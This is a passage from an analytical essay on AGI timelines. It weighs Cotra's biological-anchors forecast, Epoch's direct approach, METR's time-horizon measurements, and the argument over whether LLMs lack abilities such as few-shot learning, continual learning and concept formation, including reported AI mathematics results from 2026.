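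The last step was to decide how long each example had to be. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is almost immediate when the model is predicting the next word, but may take months when it is learning to manage a construction project. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

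Cotra divided the range into short, medium and long horizons and added three other reference points, or anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to the age of 32. The genome anchor is based on a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons, treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. She gave each anchor a weight and assigned 10 per cent to the possibility that they were all far too low.

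She also forecast when somebody could afford these amounts, based on trends in the price of computing, companies' willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms. Together, her estimates gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model's probability of transformative AI was about 8 per cent before 2030 and 78 per cent before 2100.

### Which number was wrong?

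Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review used John Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, this error explains about three quarters of the gap.

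Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because she suspected that researchers make faster progress on narrow problems with clear benchmarks. Even the study's unadjusted rate meant that algorithms became only 1.7 times as efficient each year. Later research found that the apparent rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

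The table shows how much the error matters. It starts from the roughly 10^23 operations that GPT-3 took in 2020 and assumes constant growth. (Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own dates were later than those in the fourth column.)

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
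| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2038 |

On these figures, developers passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025. Few people think the models of that year were transformative, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of only 5 per cent. The other anchors remain untested. The dates in the last column also assume that companies can keep multiplying physical computing power by 3.6 every year. Twelve years of such growth, from 2026 to 2038, would multiply it by almost five million.

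When Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion and finds it encouraging for forecasting. But the people who now expect AGI in about 2030 have seen much the same data, so their agreement doesn't test the model. Although the review makes a good case that Cotra underestimated the speed of progress, it can't show that she was right about the distance to AGI, because AGI hasn't been built yet.

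The calculation assumes that a model trained with brain-like amounts of computation would have brain-like abilities. Sarma and colleagues object that this link is "assumed rather than demonstrated", and that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude. In a reader comment that Astral Codex Ten republished in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objected to how Cotra had estimated the gap between machine learning and the brain. The estimate relied partly on comparisons between other artificial devices and natural ones, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained hardly any information about the algorithms of 2020. But Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the gain from the Transformer suggests that algorithms matter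 a great deal.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits. He argues that training one enormous model is a brute-force way to get AGI, and somebody may find a cheaper way first, so the date when brute force becomes affordable is a rough latest date. This is a reasonable use of the method, but only for someone who already thinks brute force would work.

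### Text that could pass for a person's

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which bases the estimate on the scaling formula instead of the brain. The reducible loss (the part above E) also measures how easily an ideal judge, who knows exactly how people and the model write, could tell their writing apart. The smaller this loss is, the more text the judge needs.

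Suppose the judge begins with even odds and wants to be 90 per cent sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. The average number of tokens needed is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, divided by the reducible loss. With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.246, so the judge needs about nine tokens. Training with a hundred times more compute would raise this to about 18.

The forecaster then chooses a length of text that would matter. If a model could write whole research papers that nobody could tell from those of scientists, the argument goes, it could do the scientists' work. Taking a paper as 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss must fall to 0.00022. The table gives the training compute that the formula then requires, first for the ideal judge and then for a human expert who needs 50 times as much text. (The factor of 50 is only an illustration.)

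| Judge | Constants of 2022 | Constants of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 × 10^43 operations | 6 × 10^39 operations |
| Human expert | 3 × 10^32 operations | 2 × 10^30 operations |

Training GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 operations. Two fits to the same experiments give estimates for the ideal judge that differ by a factor of about 6,000, and the guess about the human judge's skill changes the estimate by a factor of billions. All four figures also come from extending the formula far beyond any model anyone has trained.

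Barnett and Besiroglu treat such results as upper limits, because a model could be very useful and still be easy to recognise as a machine. *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out in its review of such forecasts that the direct approach, like Cotra's method, relies on the scaling hypothesis. The direct approach has the advantage of using a property of language models instead of a comparison with animals.

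The weak point is the step from writing like a scientist to doing a scientist's work. A biology paper reports an experiment that somebody carried out. A model could invent measurements that even an ideal judge of text might not be able to tell from real ones, but they would be useless to anyone who wanted to know what the cells did. The problem is smaller in mathematics, where the whole proof is on the page.

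The direct approach can't be checked against its forecasts yet because none of the dates has arrived, but developers have since moved away from the quantity it measures. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at its work without making its writing harder to tell from a human's. This doesn't contradict an upper limit, but it makes that limit less informative.

### How METR measures a time horizon

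METR's time horizons measure what models can do, without relying on the brain or the loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) mainly reports the 50 per cent horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in minutes, or fail at it.

METR first paid people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and timed them. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, and all involved software or research. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is:

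chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 95 per cent of 50-minute tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. Few employers would accept work that is right half the time, so METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

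| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's list of January 2026. Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. The trend is still very steep, but its rate depends on the starting year. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are about four months.

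METR also replaced many of its tasks for the January update. The new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the margins of error of the old ones, so the results don't depend heavily on one set of tasks.

But a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

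This could have made progress look faster while models were crossing that easy stretch, but it doesn't explain the speed of progress in 2025. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was already beyond the easy stretch by then, yet it doubled about every four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, even if METR's correction took the full 20 per cent off the value for Opus 4.5.

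### Where the measurements run out

By the spring of 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. It had few left, so it gave only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In June it got three incompatible figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust.

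METR then looked for harder tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needed judgment than at programming. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

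METR's own staff judged the designs, and two kinds of task are a small sample. But the earlier curve left out both kinds of work, and they show why a 16-hour horizon in programming doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon in everything. METR had acknowledged this problem in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and tried to estimate horizons for other activities, such as driving and using a computer, from less reliable data.

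Programming inside a company may also differ from programming in a test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's curve had predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, whereas benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. The OpenAI comparison covers only four months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But if the gap persists, forecasters will have to base any claim about AI replacing employees on the slower trend.

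### Choosing a destination

Even a perfect measurement of the trend would not show how long a horizon AGI needs. Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times 16 hours, so getting there from 16 hours would take about seven doublings (2^7 = 128). The table shows how long it would take to reach this and some other targets.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
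|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three working weeks (120 hours) | 2.9 | 9 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |
| Forty working years (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 36 months | 49 months | 86 months |

Forecasters disagree about the target. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's forecasts extend METR's trend to the horizon at which its members think AI could do a company's programming, then allow for AI speeding up further research. Kokotajlo has reduced the horizon he requires from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings his date forward by about five months at the fastest of these rates and eleven at the slowest. He may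 have had good reasons for the change, but they couldn't have come from METR's trend, which is the same whichever horizon he requires.

Astral Codex Ten reports a lower guess from the AI Futures Project, that AI could begin seriously improving itself when its horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. It adds that this might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale. It also argues that AGI probably doesn't need a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks, and many employees leave before a long project ends. That seems right for much ordinary work, but somebody has to divide the project, and errors accumulate unless somebody catches them. If a project consists of 250 daily tasks that must all be right, a worker who gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake has only an 8 per cent chance of success.

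The table gives optimists some support. Raising the target from three weeks to a whole career multiplies it by several hundred, but at four months per doubling this adds only about three years. If AGI is simply a matter of a long enough horizon, then even a large error in the required length changes the date little.

The trend itself is a more serious source of error. Doublings could slow down as companies run short of money or suitable practice tasks, or speed up if AI makes research faster. METR thinks this has already happened at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But a forecaster can state the rate as a condition. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it will reach 2,000 hours in about July 2028. People can check this as the months pass, provided METR can find tasks that long.

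The forecaster must also assume that a system with a 2,000-hour horizon would be AGI. This is most plausible under OpenAI's economic definition, if the tasks represent most kinds of paid work, and much less plausible under Tsvi's. METR can place a task on its scale only if somebody knows roughly how long it takes a person. Nobody knows that for founding a science that doesn't exist yet, so such work can't be placed on the scale at all, even as a longer task than programming.

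A threshold can still be useful to people who don't believe it marks AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, governments should rethink plans that assume AGI will arrive late. A government can do this without deciding how much further away AGI is.

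## Do current systems lack something that more scale cannot supply?

People who think the current recipe lacks a major idea usually point to things that humans do fairly easily and LLMs do badly. If attainable scaling can't produce every ability that AGI requires, the recipe isn't sufficient, however steep the trends are. The table lists the four abilities that critics mention most often. Each needs a criterion for judging whether LLMs have acquired it.

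| Ability | What would count as having it |
|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Matching a person's skill in an unfamiliar subject after about as much practice as the person needed |
| Continuing to learn after training | Doing a new job clearly better in the sixth month than in the first, without retraining by the developer |
| Forming new concepts | Introducing an idea that nobody supplied and that experts then use in their own work |
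| Reliability over long work | Finishing a project of many months unaided, and correcting mistakes along the way |

### Learning from few examples

The best-known recent argument that current systems lack something comes from Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the era of scaling at OpenAI. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that LLMs generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they make much poorer use of what they have learned when a situation differs from their training.

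Sutskever imagines two students who both do very well at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks LLMs are like the first student but with even more practice, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain why a model can excel at contests and still struggle to fix a bug in an ordinary program. It introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

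Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly, which may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn to program and do algebra from few examples, and our ancestors did neither, so he concludes that people have a better general method of learning than current models. He says he has ideas about what this method is but won't discuss them publicly. He also allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

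In the same interview, Sutskever doubted that making models 100 times larger would transform everything. Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified within days that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. Since he and people who think the recipe is sufficient both expect steady gains, more such gains are no reason to prefer their view to his. He also has a stake in the matter, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised 3 billion dollars to pursue its own research.

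An essay from the same month, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, uses the computer game StarCraft II to estimate how much faster people learn than AI systems. DeepMind's AlphaStar first studied a large collection of human games, then needed 60,000 years of simulated practice to reach the top league. A professional who had played every waking hour from birth to the age of 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. The essay argues that more data can't make up for this difference, because many skills leave few records. For example, psychotherapy sessions are private, so there are hardly any transcripts to train on.

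AlphaStar dates from 2019 and isn't a language model, but for language the ratio is even larger. Children have heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 12 or so, and Llama 3 trained on roughly 100,000 times as much text. The 2022 scaling formula suggests how badly the usual method would do with a child's share. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, and for a model that reads them once, the data penalty alone would be 2.2. The loss could then never fall below about 3.9. Such a model would give the right next token a probability of 2 per cent, compared with Chinchilla's 14. (This extends the formula well below the amounts of text it was fitted to, so the figures are rough.)

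The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests whether networks need so much text. Its organisers gave entrants 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, including children's books, subtitles and transcribed conversation, and then tested the models on grammar and comprehension. In one test, the model is given two nearly identical sentences and must assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. The winning team changed its network so that each layer could draw on all the earlier ones, and went through the text hundreds of times. Its model beat some that had trained on trillions of words. In the second year, the organisers found that entries that used more computing power generally scored higher, so a developer can partly replace text with computation.

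In the dialogue with Tsvi, Abram Demski says BabyLM was the main reason he stopped seeing the need for data as fundamental. As he understands the results, Transformers with a few adjustments can reach the level of GPT-2 when trained on about as much text as a human encounters. Tsvi replied that this means they do much worse than LLMs trained in the usual way. That is true, and they also do much worse than a child. For example, a 12-year-old can work out how many trophies are on a table when a third is added to two, which GPT-2 couldn't.

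BabyLM is therefore some evidence for K, the hypothesis that the recipe needs only modest changes, because modest changes greatly reduced the amount of training text needed. Someone who favours M, the hypothesis that a major idea is missing, can say that grammar was the easy part. The contest would be stronger evidence against M if a model trained on as much text as a child encounters words could reason like a child.

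Demski's other reply is that larger models learn more from each example. Present LLMs may be like a parrot that has read the whole internet, and a bigger network might learn more from less text. If so, scaling itself would narrow the gap, as R (the hypothesis that the recipe suffices) predicts.

Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, thinks the comparison with people is more puzzling than either side admits. Networks need enormous amounts of text in pretraining, yet in narrow, like-for-like comparisons they learn about as efficiently as brains. In one experiment, researchers raised chicks in chambers where they saw little except a single object on a screen, then trained networks on simulated video of what the chicks had seen. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. LLMs have also learned from a single grammar book to translate a language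 with a couple of hundred speakers.

Gwern finds none of the usual explanations for the large gap in pretraining convincing. He doubts that visual input explains it, because most of what people see is repetitive and blind people often have normal reasoning ability. He also doubts that it comes from children choosing what to learn from, because they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. He guesses that brains are very large networks that learn in unusually big steps from small, varied experience, so they do badly for years and then generalise well, but he thinks this idea is unlikely to be right. If it were right, what current systems lack would be a different way of training the networks we already have, which is closer to K than to M.

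### An algorithm that nobody has found

Other critics think the gap is much deeper. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and LLMs don't have. All 8 billion people have essentially the same brain design, and any of them can learn industrial design or how to steer an unfamiliar robot without an engineer adapting their brain first. The instructions for building that brain fit into the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Those instructions changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which their ancestors on the African savannah didn't need.

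Byrnes infers that people have a fairly simple, very general learning algorithm. He locates it in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which repeats much the same arrangement of neurons about 100 million times. He thinks companies lack this algorithm and are making up for it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. He guesses that someone who found it could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card.

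The brain proves that some physical process can learn in this way, and with far less data than an LLM needs. But LLMs might still reach AGI by a less efficient route, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings as birds do. Byrnes says he believes LLMs will never reach AGI, but that he won't argue for this in the essay. People would have the same brains whether or not LLMs could become AGI, so the brain is evidence that another route exists, but it doesn't favour M over R.

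Gwern also doubts that the brain has a better way of learning. Scientists have proposed biological learning rules since 1949, and none has worked better than backpropagation, the standard calculation of how to adjust each parameter in a network. Byrnes would answer that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another and none is complete, so we can learn little about the cortex from programs based on them. That defence is fair, but it also means nobody can yet check his claim by building what he describes.

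### Puzzles and games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to measuring how well a system learns something new from a few observations. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour each shape according to how many holes it has. Every puzzle has been solved by ordinary people within two attempts. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released this version in March 2025, the leading models scored below 5 per cent. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 per cent.

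ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what they learned to harder levels. People can solve all the games. Models are scored on how many moves they make compared with a person, and a model that takes ten times as many to finish a level gets only 1 per cent for it. The best score at launch was 0.50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

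On the same day Astra also scored 99.9 per cent. The score of 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the text a model can use as it works. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals. But the current recipe includes harnesses, so the higher score better indicates what the whole recipe can do, provided that OpenAI's features also help with tasks unlike these games.

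These results are strong evidence against the view that LLMs cannot work out unfamiliar rules for themselves, and they favour R and K over that version of M. A defender of M can reply that each game is short, has simple hidden rules and shows clearly whether the player has won, so developers who had seen the format could have built thousands of similar games for practice. ARC Prize keeps its scoring games unpublished, which rules out memorising them but not practising on similar ones. A new format would be a better test, since ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both lost much of their difficulty within a year of release. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

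### Learning on the job

An LLM's parameters normally stop changing when its developer finishes training it. After that, it keeps what it learns from a user only as long as the text stays in its context or in notes saved by the software running the model. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would fill a million-token context in less than eight working weeks.

Patel has long argued that this is a serious limitation, and Sutskever agrees. Sutskever thinks the term AGI misled people into expecting a finished system that already knows how to do every job. By that standard, he says, a human isn't an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In his view, such a system would do part of its learning on the job.

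AlphaStar, which did not learn from the matches it played, shows why this could matter. Some leading StarCraft II players think its results stopped improving because, with only about 200 players in the top league in each region, its opponents kept meeting it and worked out its habits. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* suggests that the machine has the advantage in five games played in one sitting but would lose it to the human over 100 games in a month. The AlphaStar story is only an anecdote, but a month of games against the same opponents would be a good way to test any system.

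Most benchmarks give a fixed model a fixed set of questions, so they can't show whether it would improve with experience. ARC-AGI-3 does measure learning, but only within one game, and Astra's two scores suggest that better handling of context can help a great deal over the length of a game. Supporters of R can add that companies keep releasing new models, which can learn from what earlier ones did. Supporters of M doubt that notes can replace practice. A violinist who forgot each day's playing overnight and had only written notes about it wouldn't improve much. Nobody has published a test that could settle the disagreement, because such a test would have to follow one system through months of real work.

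### Ideas that nobody supplied

Tsvi thinks the central question is whether a system can originate ideas. Someone who works out a known theorem without having read it has originated the idea, even though it isn't new. It's hard to tell whether an LLM has done this or is repeating something from its training data, which includes so much of what people have written. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from whether systems can solve problems that nobody has solved.

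FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics questions that specialists wrote for Epoch AI, is a step towards such problems. A program can check the answers. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra solved 42 of the 43 questions in a corrected version, and it solved the last one soon afterwards. This counts against the view that LLMs would always fail once mathematics departed from the textbook. But the people who wrote the questions already knew how to answer them, so a defender of M can say that the models only had to combine existing methods.

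That reply doesn't work for open problems, though a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published work that Bloom had missed.

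Seven months later, OpenAI announced a real solution. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Mathematicians had long believed that the best arrangements were essentially those based on a square grid, in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1, so their advantage over the grid increases without limit as n increases. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics.

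In August the company published ten more results on long-standing problems, each of which took less than $2,000 of computing at the company's own prices. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

### How much of the new mathematics is right?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a result the company thought worth publishing. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a spokesman said nearly all the results came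 from one AI agent acting on one instruction.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One had a wrong plus or minus sign, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also corrected 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, from late November 2026, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors that may be serious.

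People have been slow to check the rest partly because much of it is hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight into the bin.

A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof contains no false step, but people still have to confirm that the formal version means what they think it means. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they contained different arguments. The team's leader thinks the code probably does solve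 the problem.

OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists raises a different difficulty, because it may be valid without solving the problem it addresses. The theory describes the forces between subatomic particles, and putting it on a firm mathematical footing is half of another famous prize problem. A committee of five physicists accepted the Lean version of the proof in November. But the physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes the weak kind of existence that the model proved.

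Even with these doubts, LLMs have clearly produced new mathematics. In November 2025, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why LLMs had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more scale would change this. The result on Erdős's problem appeared six months later. This argument is now much weaker, though the essay also gave other reasons for thinking AGI is far away.

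### Proofs and concepts

A new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new concept. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. This fits the view that LLMs can supply enormous amounts of skilled labour once someone has had the idea. The other half of the problem is proving that the theory allows no massless particles. Witten knows of no earlier work that would give a model a similar start, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model found one soon, that would be much stronger evidence against M.

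The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, may be such a case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, which accepted every step. In March, before anyone had announced a proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said that solving the problem would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

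If Tao was right, the proof contains a major new idea. But nobody has yet extracted one from the 17 million lines, and the report doesn't make clear how much of the work was Alpöge's. A defender of M can suggest that the idea came from Alpöge, or that Tao was wrong and the proof is an immense accumulation of known methods. People who read the proof over the coming months should be able to judge. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and comparing the two may show what each one needed.

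Some of the other results are surprising because they contradict what experts believed. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain problems. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that independent examination was still under way later that month. In late November the company claimed to have found exactly how the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows, and a method from 1969 takes about n to the power 2.81. OpenAI claims that the best possible exponent is 2.25, whereas many researchers had expected 2. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* notes that other mathematicians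 had yet to review the result. If these claims are confirmed, models are doing more than repeating the majority opinion in their training data.

It would also help to know who chose the questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the problems in the October manuscripts, because the problems were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer when a reporter asked. Choosing a fruitful question is closer to what Tsvi means by originating an idea than answering one is, so we might learn more about this gap from knowing who chose the questions than from many more proofs.

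All these results also have an advantage over most original work, because a program can check a proof. Supporters of R expect the skill to carry over to subjects without such a check, while supporters of M expect it to stay mostly in mathematics and programming. Understanding AI takes the second possibility seriously and describes hypothetical models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

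### Reliability over long work

The same advantage makes these systems' long-running work hard to interpret. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, a total of roughly a century of agent time. This shows that the recipe can sustain a joint effort of that size, and it favours R and K over the claim that errors must accumulate until long projects collapse. But Lean can catch a false step before anyone builds on it. The result may not extend to projects where mistakes can go unnoticed for years, such as opening a factory in the wrong town.

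Developers also find it harder to train models on long tasks. In Patel's interview, Sutskever explains that in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it has finished its attempt and received a score. A value function would help by estimating along the way how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad before the game ends. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says that developers could achieve the same results without them, only more slowly. If he is right, more computation and modest changes to training can overcome this obstacle. He thinks the deeper problem is generalisation.

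Byrnes has proposed the most demanding test of an AI's ability to carry out long projects. The AI would have to write a business plan, found a company and grow its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human intervention. He compares current systems to people who could do parts of this but needed angels to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on course.

This is a good criterion because he stated it in advance and nobody could meet it by practising on a benchmark. But hardly any individual person could meet it, so an AI could fail it and still be AGI under OpenAI's economic definition. A smaller version would be more informative now. Somebody could give a system a modest sum and the accounts and orders of an ordinary business, such as a bakery, and leave it alone for a year in which suppliers fail and the rules change. The system's supporters and critics could agree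 beforehand how much human help would count as failure.

Tsvi's predictions are easier to compare with events. The first was that LLMs would probably not do insightful science by themselves, and the mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against it. The second was that they would not come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. This is undecided, because mathematicians need time to discover which ideas they want to use. The third was that no LLM would match its contemporaries with hundreds of times less training data. BabyLM's models used far less data than that, but they remained years behind the leading ones, so this prediction has held. Sutskever's view is harder for outsiders to check because he keeps his account of what is missing private. They can still measure how much practice a model needs to learn something new. If it remains thousands of times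 more than a person needs while scores on everything else keep rising, that will support his view.

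## If an idea is missing, would ordinary research soon find it?

Even if LLMs lack a major idea that AGI needs, AGI could still be close, because somebody might have the idea next year. Many people who doubt that current methods are sufficient expect the gap to cause only a short delay, because they think developers are good enough at finding improvements to find whatever is missing.

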